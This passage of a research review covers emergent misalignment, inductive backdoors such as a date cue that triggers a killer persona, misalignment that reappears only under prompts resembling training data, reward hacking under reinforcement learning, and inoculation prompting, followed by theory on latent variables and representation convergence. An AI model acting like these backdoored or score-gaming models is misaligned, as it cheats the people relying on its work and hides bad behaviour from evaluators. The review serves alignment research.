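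Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this idea more directly in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one field if training also penalizes changes to its answers in other fields. But the broad rule fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the model, and random disturbances affected it less. This resembles the linear model, where training finds the smallest weights that fit. The study compared two finished solutions, so it is still an inference that these advantages explain why training normally favours the broad rule.

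### Bird names and a killer robot

Betley and colleagues found stranger cases in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. They trained another on biographical facts that were harmless individually but together matched Adolf Hitler, and it took on his identity and became broadly misaligned. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning had strengthened broad persona features that were active even on unrelated inputs.

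One case depends on a date, as grue does. The researchers trained a model on the good goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. In the first film, set in 1984, a robot of the same kind is a killer. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, although no training example had shown them. "Have good goals" and "have the goals of the Terminator in that year" both fitted the data, and the model had learned enough about the films to use the second rule.

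### The same data and different starting points

If a model's existing features decide how it generalizes, the same fine-tuning data should have different effects on models with different features. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) with OLMo3, an open model whose developers published many versions saved during its original training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some of these versions more misaligned and others slightly safer.

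The versions also differed in how they continued patterns in a prompt. In one test, the answers to the first three addition and subtraction problems were 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth problem was 68 − 60. A model could answer 8 by doing the arithmetic or 4 by continuing the sequence. A large OLMo3 model got 81% of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary tests was stable throughout.

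These results show that the fine-tuning data alone do not determine how the model generalizes. Wen and colleagues suggest that the features needed for the broader rule break down and recover during training, but they did not show this for insecure code.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment on training history. The researchers first changed a model's default behaviour, then fine-tuned it on something else under a particular prompt. What the model learned in the second stage spread more widely to other prompts than it did without the first stage. The model's internal representations of the prompts also became more similar to its default representation. The earlier training caused the change in generalization, but the evidence that the representations played a role is only correlational.

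### Is there one evil persona?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single malicious persona explains emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close a model's activations for each of 822 test questions were to its average activations for the training questions. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, answers to questions closer to the training data were rated more evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. The correlation was close to zero before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

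These are correlations, but Li and colleagues also changed the training data. They rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The advice versions produced much more misalignment, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Most of the test questions resembled requests for advice, so the result supports the idea that similarity to the training data matters.

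Li and colleagues also compared models by the direction in which their activations differed between misaligned and aligned answers. The directions were similar for a model trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice, but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised that rate to 15.3%.

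This is good evidence against there being a single misalignment direction that works for every dataset. It does not undermine the finding that steering with particular features causes misaligned answers in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different combinations of features, and that the insecure code dataset was the most unusual. There seem to be several related bad characters, each closer to some training data than to others.

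### Removing a feature during training

To show that features decide which rule a model learns, researchers need to change the features during training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They identify directions in a model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept, remove them throughout fine-tuning so that training cannot use them to reduce the error, and restore them afterwards.

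The linear model shows why this can work. If we set b to zero during training, the model cannot use grueness, and gradient descent gives u = 1/a and v = 0. When we restore b, the output for a green stone after t is exactly 1, however large b is.

In Casademunt and colleagues' tests with insecure code, removing concepts during training reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, even though the training data were unchanged and the models still learned the coding task. This is some of the most direct evidence that the features available to a model cause it to generalize one way instead of another. But someone has to know which concept to remove. A model could learn from stones seen before t equally well without colour or without grue, and a grue speaker would choose to remove colour.

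### Describing the same data differently

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training data rather than the model's features. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered other questions in Spanish and capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without them.

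This is probably because training corrects errors. With the instruction in place, the model already gives Spanish a high probability, so training has little error to correct and little effect on the model's default language. Capitals still have a low probability, so training makes them more likely in general.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that described the subtle errors in the code worked as well. A very similar instruction that did not mention errors did not have this effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

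In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob." This instruction worked about as well as telling the model to speak Spanish, though it had not worked before the model learned about Bob. A similar experiment with an assistant named Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. The model's existing associations with a name therefore changed what it learned from the same answers.

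Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently tested the method on a problem like the one with cows and grass. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. When they instructed the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, it kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. Instructions that named an unrelated concept worked much less well.

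The more an instruction made the original model misbehave, the better it usually worked as inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers.

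### Misalignment that depends on a cue

With inoculation, the training data also fit the rule "misbehave if the prompt looks like the training prompts, and otherwise behave well." Dubiński and colleagues found that models often learn such rules, both from inoculation and from other methods of preventing emergent misalignment.

One of those methods is to mix bad data with good data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. The models seemed safe on the standard test questions, but not when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string.

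| Share of insecure code in the data | Prompt | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Standard | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Standard | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 90% | Answer as a Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were poisonous recipes for fish, and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

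Training on good data afterwards had similar limits. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misaligned answers on their test. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 good conversations, but prompts that resembled the code data could still bring the misalignment back. The standard test could not distinguish a model that had become safe from one that was safe only without such prompts.

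After inoculation, the training instruction could trigger misalignment, and so could a harmless sentence of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. Misalignment was less common when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back the unwanted behaviour if it produces activations similar to those from the inoculated training data. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. This finding fits the idea that the model's features determine which prompts count as alike, but it is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models.

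### Later tests of inoculation

Inoculation has also worked in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, according to the summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). Models had learned to cheat on tasks to get higher scores, and this led to much worse behaviour elsewhere. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though they still learned to cheat. Inoculation seems less effective against the cheating itself, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and colleagues in which it gave only partial protection.

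The same paper cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt during training, regardless of its meaning. A model could then learn to connect the bad behaviour with that prompt, which would help explain why similar prompts bring the behaviour back. This can't explain the whole benefit, because irrelevant instructions did little in experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Wichers and colleagues.

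*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer method that marks harmful data with an invented token to separate it more clearly from good data. When models were trained on risky advice written in German or in the style of Shakespeare, the method suppressed the spread of misalignment, but the language or style spread to unmarked conversations. Ordinary inoculation prompts suppressed misalignment better.

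*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes giving the inoculation prompt to most of the data and different prompts to the 5% of examples known to be clean. The model sees good behaviour with these other prompts, which gives it evidence against misbehaving in general. On average over six tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour that remained after training, and varied prompts for the clean examples worked better than a single neutral one. In a test with poetic writing, the single neutral prompt left more of the unwanted behaviour than giving every example the inoculation prompt did.

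## When two learners must have translatable concepts

Models with different features can learn different rules from the same examples, so when must two learners have concepts that we can translate into each other? The learners could be two models, two people, or a model and a person.

Most of the mathematics on this question concerns latent variables, which are unobserved quantities included in a model to explain observations. A coin's bias, for example, explains how often it lands heads.

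### The same data from different latent variables

Suppose that students take two tests, and that a psychologist explains their scores by a verbal ability v and a numerical ability n. The two abilities are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Measured from the average, the scores are

test 1 = 0.8v + 0.6n and test 2 = 0.6v + 0.8n.

A second psychologist prefers to speak of general ability, g = (v + n)/√2, and a leaning towards verbal work, d = (v − n)/√2. In these terms the scores are

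test 1 = 0.99g + 0.14d and test 2 = 0.99g − 0.14d.

The variables g and d are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The two models therefore predict the same pattern of scores, and we could not decide between them however many students we tested. As with green and grue, we can define either pair of variables in terms of the other.

The psychologists may still generalize differently. A new course that adds 1 to v and leaves n unchanged raises the scores by 0.8 and 0.6. A course that adds 1 to g and leaves d unchanged raises both by 0.99. Someone who expects each course to change only one ability will therefore make different predictions depending on which abilities they believe in.

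Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. The psychologists' model is not identifiable because a pair of independent bell curves looks the same from every angle, so rotating the latent variables doesn't change the distribution of observations.

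If the latent variables are independent but do not follow bell curves, and the observations are weighted sums of them, we can recover the variables except for their order, sign and scale. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so we recover the variables by looking for the combinations of observations that are furthest from a bell curve. This method is called independent component analysis, and engineers use it to separate mixed signals.

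The problem returns if the observations can depend on the latent variables in more complicated ways. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes a construction that finds independent latent variables for almost any data. Take the heights and weights of adults. The first latent variable is a person's height percentile, and the second is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The second is equally likely to take any value whatever the first is, so the two are independent. Together they determine height and weight exactly. We could also start with the weight percentile and then use the height percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs reproduce the data perfectly, as do infinitely many others, and none has to correspond to causes such as genes and diet.

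Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). In a disentangled representation, each learned variable follows a single factor in the data, such as an object's shape or position. Any set of two or more independent latent variables has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution in which every variable depends on all the original ones. A method trained only on images therefore cannot identify which set produced them.

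Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors. They point out that learning useful latent variables may still be possible in practice, but it requires an inductive bias towards particular latent variables and data that suit that bias.

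### Assumptions that make latent variables recoverable

One way to recover latent variables is to use more information than the observations alone. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe methods that use the order of observations in time, or another observed variable that affects the latent ones.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses class labels. If pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator" and "ocean", and pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean", comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "shell" from "ocean". To recover every concept that varies between classes, the theorem requires, for each concept, a group of classes in which only one class has it and the others together have all the remaining concepts. Dog breeds fail this condition if the only concepts are "barks" and "furry" and every breed has both. When the condition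 holds, along with some further technical conditions and a preference for few links between classes and concepts, each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true concept, though perhaps on a different scale.

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) gives a theorem that needs no labels. It assumes that the latent variables form clusters, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and that a function made of finitely many linear pieces, as in many neural networks, turns them into the observations. The clusters must also be irregular enough that no stretching, rotating or shifting maps the whole arrangement onto itself. Under these and some other conditions, the latent variables of any two models that fit the data differ only by stretching, rotating and shifting. Wu describes this as trading one set of assumptions for another. The same observations could have come from a process that breaks the assumptions,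 so anyone who relies on the theorem needs a reason beyond the observations to believe them.

Two learners can also agree with each other without matching the process that generated the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates this match from getting the same representation every time a model is trained. An earlier theorem discussed in the paper shows that, with unlimited data and perfect training, models that predict the next token have the same representations just before the output every time, up to a linear transformation. The paper extends this result approximately to earlier layers, provided that the later layers do not stretch or squeeze distances too much. Matching the process that generated the data requires a further assumption about that process.

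### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure that another learner's latent variables contain its own. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as detailed measurements of two distant parts of a container of gas. The agents may explain the observables with different latent variables, written Λ. The answer depends on three conditions.

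- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
- Redundancy: each observable is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell assume the first condition, and also that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from either part of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one part barely helps us predict the state of the other.

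The main lemma is that any mediator determines any redundant latent variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Because Λ is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. If R could still take either of two values with equal probability, for example, they would differ half the time. R must therefore have only one possible value once we know Λ.

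By the translatability theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent variable is natural.

1. Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural. It is then redundant, and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines Alice's by the lemma.
2. Suppose Alice's latent variable is a function of every mediator that Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from hearing X₁ again. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. This makes it redundant, and it was already a mediator, so it is natural.

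The guarantee covers translation from Bob's latent variable to Alice's, but not necessarily the reverse, because Bob's may contain details that Alice's lacks, as it does if Bob uses all of X₁. If both latent variables are natural, each is a function of the other, so the agents have the same concept even if they name it differently.

A natural latent contains the least information that a mediator can have and the most that a redundant variable can have. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect many systems to use natural latents where they exist, because a system with limited capacity would benefit from carrying only the information it needs from one observable to the other. This is an informal argument about what training or evolution would favour, and the theorem does not prove it.

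### Two batches of coin flips

The theorems also hold approximately, with errors measured in bits of entropy. The entropy of a quantity is the average number of bits needed to record its value in the most efficient code. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a quantity whose value is already known has an entropy of 0.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is approximately redundant because the two batches have different majorities only about 2% of the time, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

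We can check this figure roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to 1 bit, which gives about 0.06 bits on average.

In the approximate version of the lemma, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful calculation halves this limit.

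The majority is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the batches. A batch with a majority of heads could have 510 heads or 990, so even when we know that both batches have a majority of heads, seeing one still helps to predict the other. The bias is approximately a natural latent, because each batch gives a good estimate of it.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. If X₁ and X₂ are single flips of the same coin of unknown bias, they are correlated, but neither flip determines anything about the other with certainty. The only redundant variable is then a constant, which does not explain the correlation, so the two flips have no natural latent. If we group the coin's flips into large batches, the batches do have an approximate one.

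### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers systems of many latent variables at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Guests come with one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk hears all of a guest's questions, fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them, and works out the answers. The aim is to minimize the total text in the fetched notebooks.

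In the mathematical version, the questions are the given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The tags are the contribution relation, which specifies which given variables each latent variable contributes to. We must be able to reconstruct each given variable from the latent variables that contribute to it.

The conditioned score of a set of questions is the total entropy of the latent variables that contribute to at least one of them. We condition each entropy on the latent variables with broader tags, which contribute to all the same given variables and to others as well. The clerk fetches these broader notebooks anyway, so the narrower ones do not have to repeat what they contain. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every set of questions.

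In a small example from *elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table compares four ways of arranging this information.

| Arrangement | Bits to read for word 1 | For words 1 and 2 | For words 2 and 3 | For all three |
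|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The single notebook has the shortest possible total length, which is all ordinary compression requires, but a clerk has to read all of it to answer a question about one word. Separate notebooks repeat the topic. The only perfect arrangement has one topic notebook for all three words and a one-bit notebook for each word. The score is therefore best when the topic is a separate concept with the right tags.

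Suppose 36 points form four clusters in two groups, and the clusters all have the same unknown shape. A good condensation of the points' positions has a latent variable for the shape, which contributes to all the points, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for what remains of each point's position. A model that instead describes each point by how it differs from all the earlier ones does well on a question about the whole set, but badly on a question about the last point, because answering it requires reading about the other 35 first.

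Perfect condensation is possible only if each given variable determines every latent variable that contributes to it. In the word example, "cat" is enough to determine that the topic is animals. In the cluster example, a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre and shape, so the condensation is approximate.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem concerns two learners who condense the same given variables. If both condensations are perfect, then for any set of given variables, one learner's latent variables that contribute to every member of the set are a function of the other learner's latent variables that do so, and vice versa. The learners may divide this information differently between broader and narrower concepts. An approximate version allows for imperfect scores, and usually requires a slightly larger collection of one learner's latent variables to recover the other's.

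Natural latents are a special case of condensation. We can put a natural latent Λ in a notebook with every tag and each observable in a notebook of its own. The score for a set of observables is then the entropy of Λ plus the entropy of each observable given Λ. By mediation, this equals the joint entropy of Λ and the observables. By redundancy, Λ adds nothing to the observables, so the score is the lowest possible. The objectivity theorem then implies that any two natural latents over the same observables are equivalent. Condensation also allows concepts at several levels, such as clusters within groups.

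### Limits of condensation

Demski notes that good condensations do not always exist, even approximately. The theory also ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks. The results depend on the assumptions that guests ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results they lead to.

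In 2026, Eisenstat listed further problems. One is that the clearest approximate results require concepts to have well-separated scales. In a picture of a tree, for example, the given variables are the colours of points, one latent variable describes the tree's overall shape, and another describes a branch. The results require that we can work out the overall shape without looking at the branch, which is reasonable for a twig but not for a branch half the size of the tree.

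A random walk, in which a position moves up or down one step at a time, has no separate scales. One learner might summarize the walk by its position halfway through, then by its positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might cut the walk at different points. Their latent variables do not match one to one, but a few of one learner's variables can predict one of the other's with reasonable confidence. Eisenstat hopes for theorems about such looser relationships, and for less artificial examples of the stronger ones.

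### A mine that Alice and Bob see differently

Suppose Alice believes that all the stones in a mine are the same colour, either green or blue. Bob thinks in terms of schmolor, where two grue things have the same schmolor, and expects the stones to be all grue or all bleen. Let X₁ be the colour of a batch examined before t, and X₂ the colour of a batch first examined after t.

| X₁ (before t) | X₂ (after t) | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
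|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 1/2 | 0 |
| Green | Blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue | Green | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue | Blue | 1/2 | 0 |

Alice and Bob agree about each batch separately, since both give green and blue equal chances. They disagree about how the batches' colours are correlated, so they fail the condition of agreement on observables. The mine's colour is a natural latent in Alice's model, and its schmolor is a natural latent in Bob's. Each latent satisfies mediation and redundancy perfectly under that learner's probabilities.

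Alice and Bob cannot build a single dictionary that works for both batches. In the first batch, Alice's "green mine" matches Bob's "grue mine". In the second, it matches his "bleen mine", because a green stone first examined after t is bleen.

Suppose instead that both batches come from before t. Alice and Bob then agree on the observables, so the theorem guarantees that their latent variables translate perfectly. But they will still bet on different colours when someone opens the mine after t. This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which allows agents to disagree about other observables. Two learners can therefore have fully translatable concepts for all the data they have seen and still generalize differently.

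The theorems about training have the same limit. Nelson and colleagues compare representations only on inputs that the data distribution can produce, so a result about models trained on stones from before t gives no guarantee about later stones.

Assuming that the latent variables are independent does not help before t either. Suppose three quarters of stones are green and the rest are blue, both before and after t. Colour is then independent of the date, but grueness is not, since 75% of the earlier stones and only 25% of the later ones are grue. A method that looks for independent variables would choose colour, but only once it had seen stones from after t. Until then, Bob can expect three quarters of the later stones to be grue.

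Evidence from after t can eventually make the learners' predictions converge, as it did for the learner who gave up grue only after seven green records in a row. The theorems then apply to the later stones as well, but by that time the evidence has already settled which predicate to project.

### Who chooses the given variables?

Condensation and natural latents remove one kind of dependence on vocabulary. Renaming the values of an observable, such as replacing "green" and "blue" with "bleen" and "grue" in the second batch, leaves all the probabilities and entropies unchanged. Two learners with the same expectations will therefore find the same natural latent whichever colour words they use. Description length still depends on the choice of words, because renaming can make a short hypothesis long.

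The results still depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose half of all stones are green, half are first examined before t, and colour is independent of the date. Then grueness is also independent of the date. We can describe each stone by its colour and date or by its grueness and date, and condense either description.

| Given variables | Notebooks | Bits to read for colour or grueness | For the date | For both |
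|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and date | Colour, date | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Colour and date | Grueness, date | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Grueness and date | Grueness, date | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grueness and date | Colour, date | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If colour is a given variable, a notebook that records colour is enough to answer a question about colour, while someone whose notebook records grueness also needs the date. If grueness is a given variable, the advantage is reversed. Goodman's symmetry between colour and grueness therefore also applies to the choice of which questions to ask.

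Using all three as given variables does not break the tie. Any two of them are independent, so no latent variable other than a constant can be redundant across two of them. But any two also determine the third, so the answers contain only 2 bits, while three separate notebooks take 3. Therefore, no perfect condensation exists. This is an example of the difficulty Demski mentions.

Both theories assume that the learners start with some shared variables. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents can agree on some way to divide their observations. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them". In *condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski explains that the learners must agree that the given variables exist, but need not agree on every question about them.

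How data is grouped into given variables also affects which latent variables are useful. In a version of condensation that uses strings of text instead of probabilities, Demski notes that a coin's bias is useless if each flip is a separate given variable, because recording a flip takes a whole bit however biased the coin is. If each given variable is a long series of flips, knowing the bias can shorten the record, so the theory favours a latent variable for it.

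Kirchner ran into the same issue when applying condensation to language models. Each given variable was the token at one position in a short piece of text. A sparse autoencoder found a useful shared concept for "once upon a time there was a" in the openings of children's stories. On randomly chosen pieces of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner thinks this is because random pieces of text have little in common from one position to the next, and that dividing sentences by grammar might give better results. The experiments compared ways of finding concepts and did not test whether two good condensations agree.

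Different learners can share some divisions more easily than others. Alice and Bob both distinguish one stone from another and early examinations from late ones. Two cameras in different places produce separate images whatever concepts their owners have. If the given variables are whole observations from different places and times, neither learner has to accept the other's colour words. In the emerald case, choosing the given variables is therefore less of a problem than the disagreement about what to expect after t.

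## How far the concepts of models and people agree

The translatability theorems give conditions under which two learners must share concepts, but nobody can check most of those conditions in a large network. Researchers have instead measured how similar trained models are to one another and, less often, to people.

Studies of this agreement have mostly tested one of two hypotheses. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner converge on the same concepts. Wentworth's version, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), is that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the internal ontology of a very capable AI system. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model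 of reality. This second hypothesis is about embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks compute to represent their inputs.

### Do pictures and their captions have the same neighbours?

Huh and colleagues compared models that had learned only from images with models that had learned only from text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the closest embeddings in the vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in the language model and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

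The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, but the score for shared neighbours reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more alike.

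Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple fits to their data. But what is simple for a network depends on its design, and most of these models have similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may also have made models more alike. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence for natural abstraction than it would be if the models had less in common.

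"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that some networks trained on pictures and on text would converge in an idealized world. These networks learn to give two observations similar embeddings if they occur close together more often than chance would predict. If pictures and text both recorded every event without losing information, observations would occur together at the same rates in both, so the networks would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions lose information. For example, it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

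### Larger samples and corrections for chance

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more pictures and captions to choose neighbours from.

| Pairs to choose from | Shared neighbours among the closest 10 | Same closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In a small sample, both models may choose the same car picture because there are few other cars. In a large sample, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers instead compared the closest 1% of the sample, agreement was stable across sample sizes. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

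A larger sample reduced agreement less between two vision models or two language models. These pairs still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. More detailed captions improved agreement between pictures and text only up to 100 to 250 words per caption, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests than those in the original study agreed with the vision model less than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the researchers instead ranked models by how well they predicted ordinary text.

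Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a model's size can inflate some similarity scores. Embeddings with more numbers can look similar by chance, and deeper models have more layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and used the result to correct the real scores.

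A measure based on the similarities between all pairs of samples had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances.

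*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two questions. The paper compares models by the shortest network of links that connects all the samples, which depends on more than each sample's immediate neighbours. More capable models agreed more on these links too. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement was much weaker and the trend with capability flattened.

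The latest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the dispute to the choice of measure. About 88% of the links that models shared in such networks joined a sample to its nearest neighbour, so these links add little to the evidence from neighbours. The correction for chance can also create a misleading trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of picking the best match, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement is still an open question.

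Two models can rank neighbours in the same order but place them at different distances. For example, three stones might be at distances 1, 2 and 3 from an emerald in one model, and 1, 4 and 9 in another. The order is enough for some kinds of generalization, such as giving each new thing the label of its closest known example. But the measured overlap in neighbours between pictures and text is too low to ensure that two learners using this method would usually choose the same example.

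*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

### Translation without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same way, we should be able to translate between their embeddings without knowing which embeddings come from the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator that does this. They trained it on a million embeddings from each of two models, which were given different texts.

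1. Small networks convert both models' embeddings into a shared format and back.
2. Other networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
3. Translating an embedding into the other model's format and back must return roughly the original.
4. Embeddings that are close together must stay close after translation.

This works only if the arrangement is irregular enough to fit together in just one way, much like the clusters in Wu's theorem. The results for translating from the model Granite to the model GTE show how well it works and where it fails. The last column gives the correct text's average rank among 8,192 candidates, ordered by similarity to the translation. Random guessing would give about 4,096.

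| Method and test texts | Average similarity to the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
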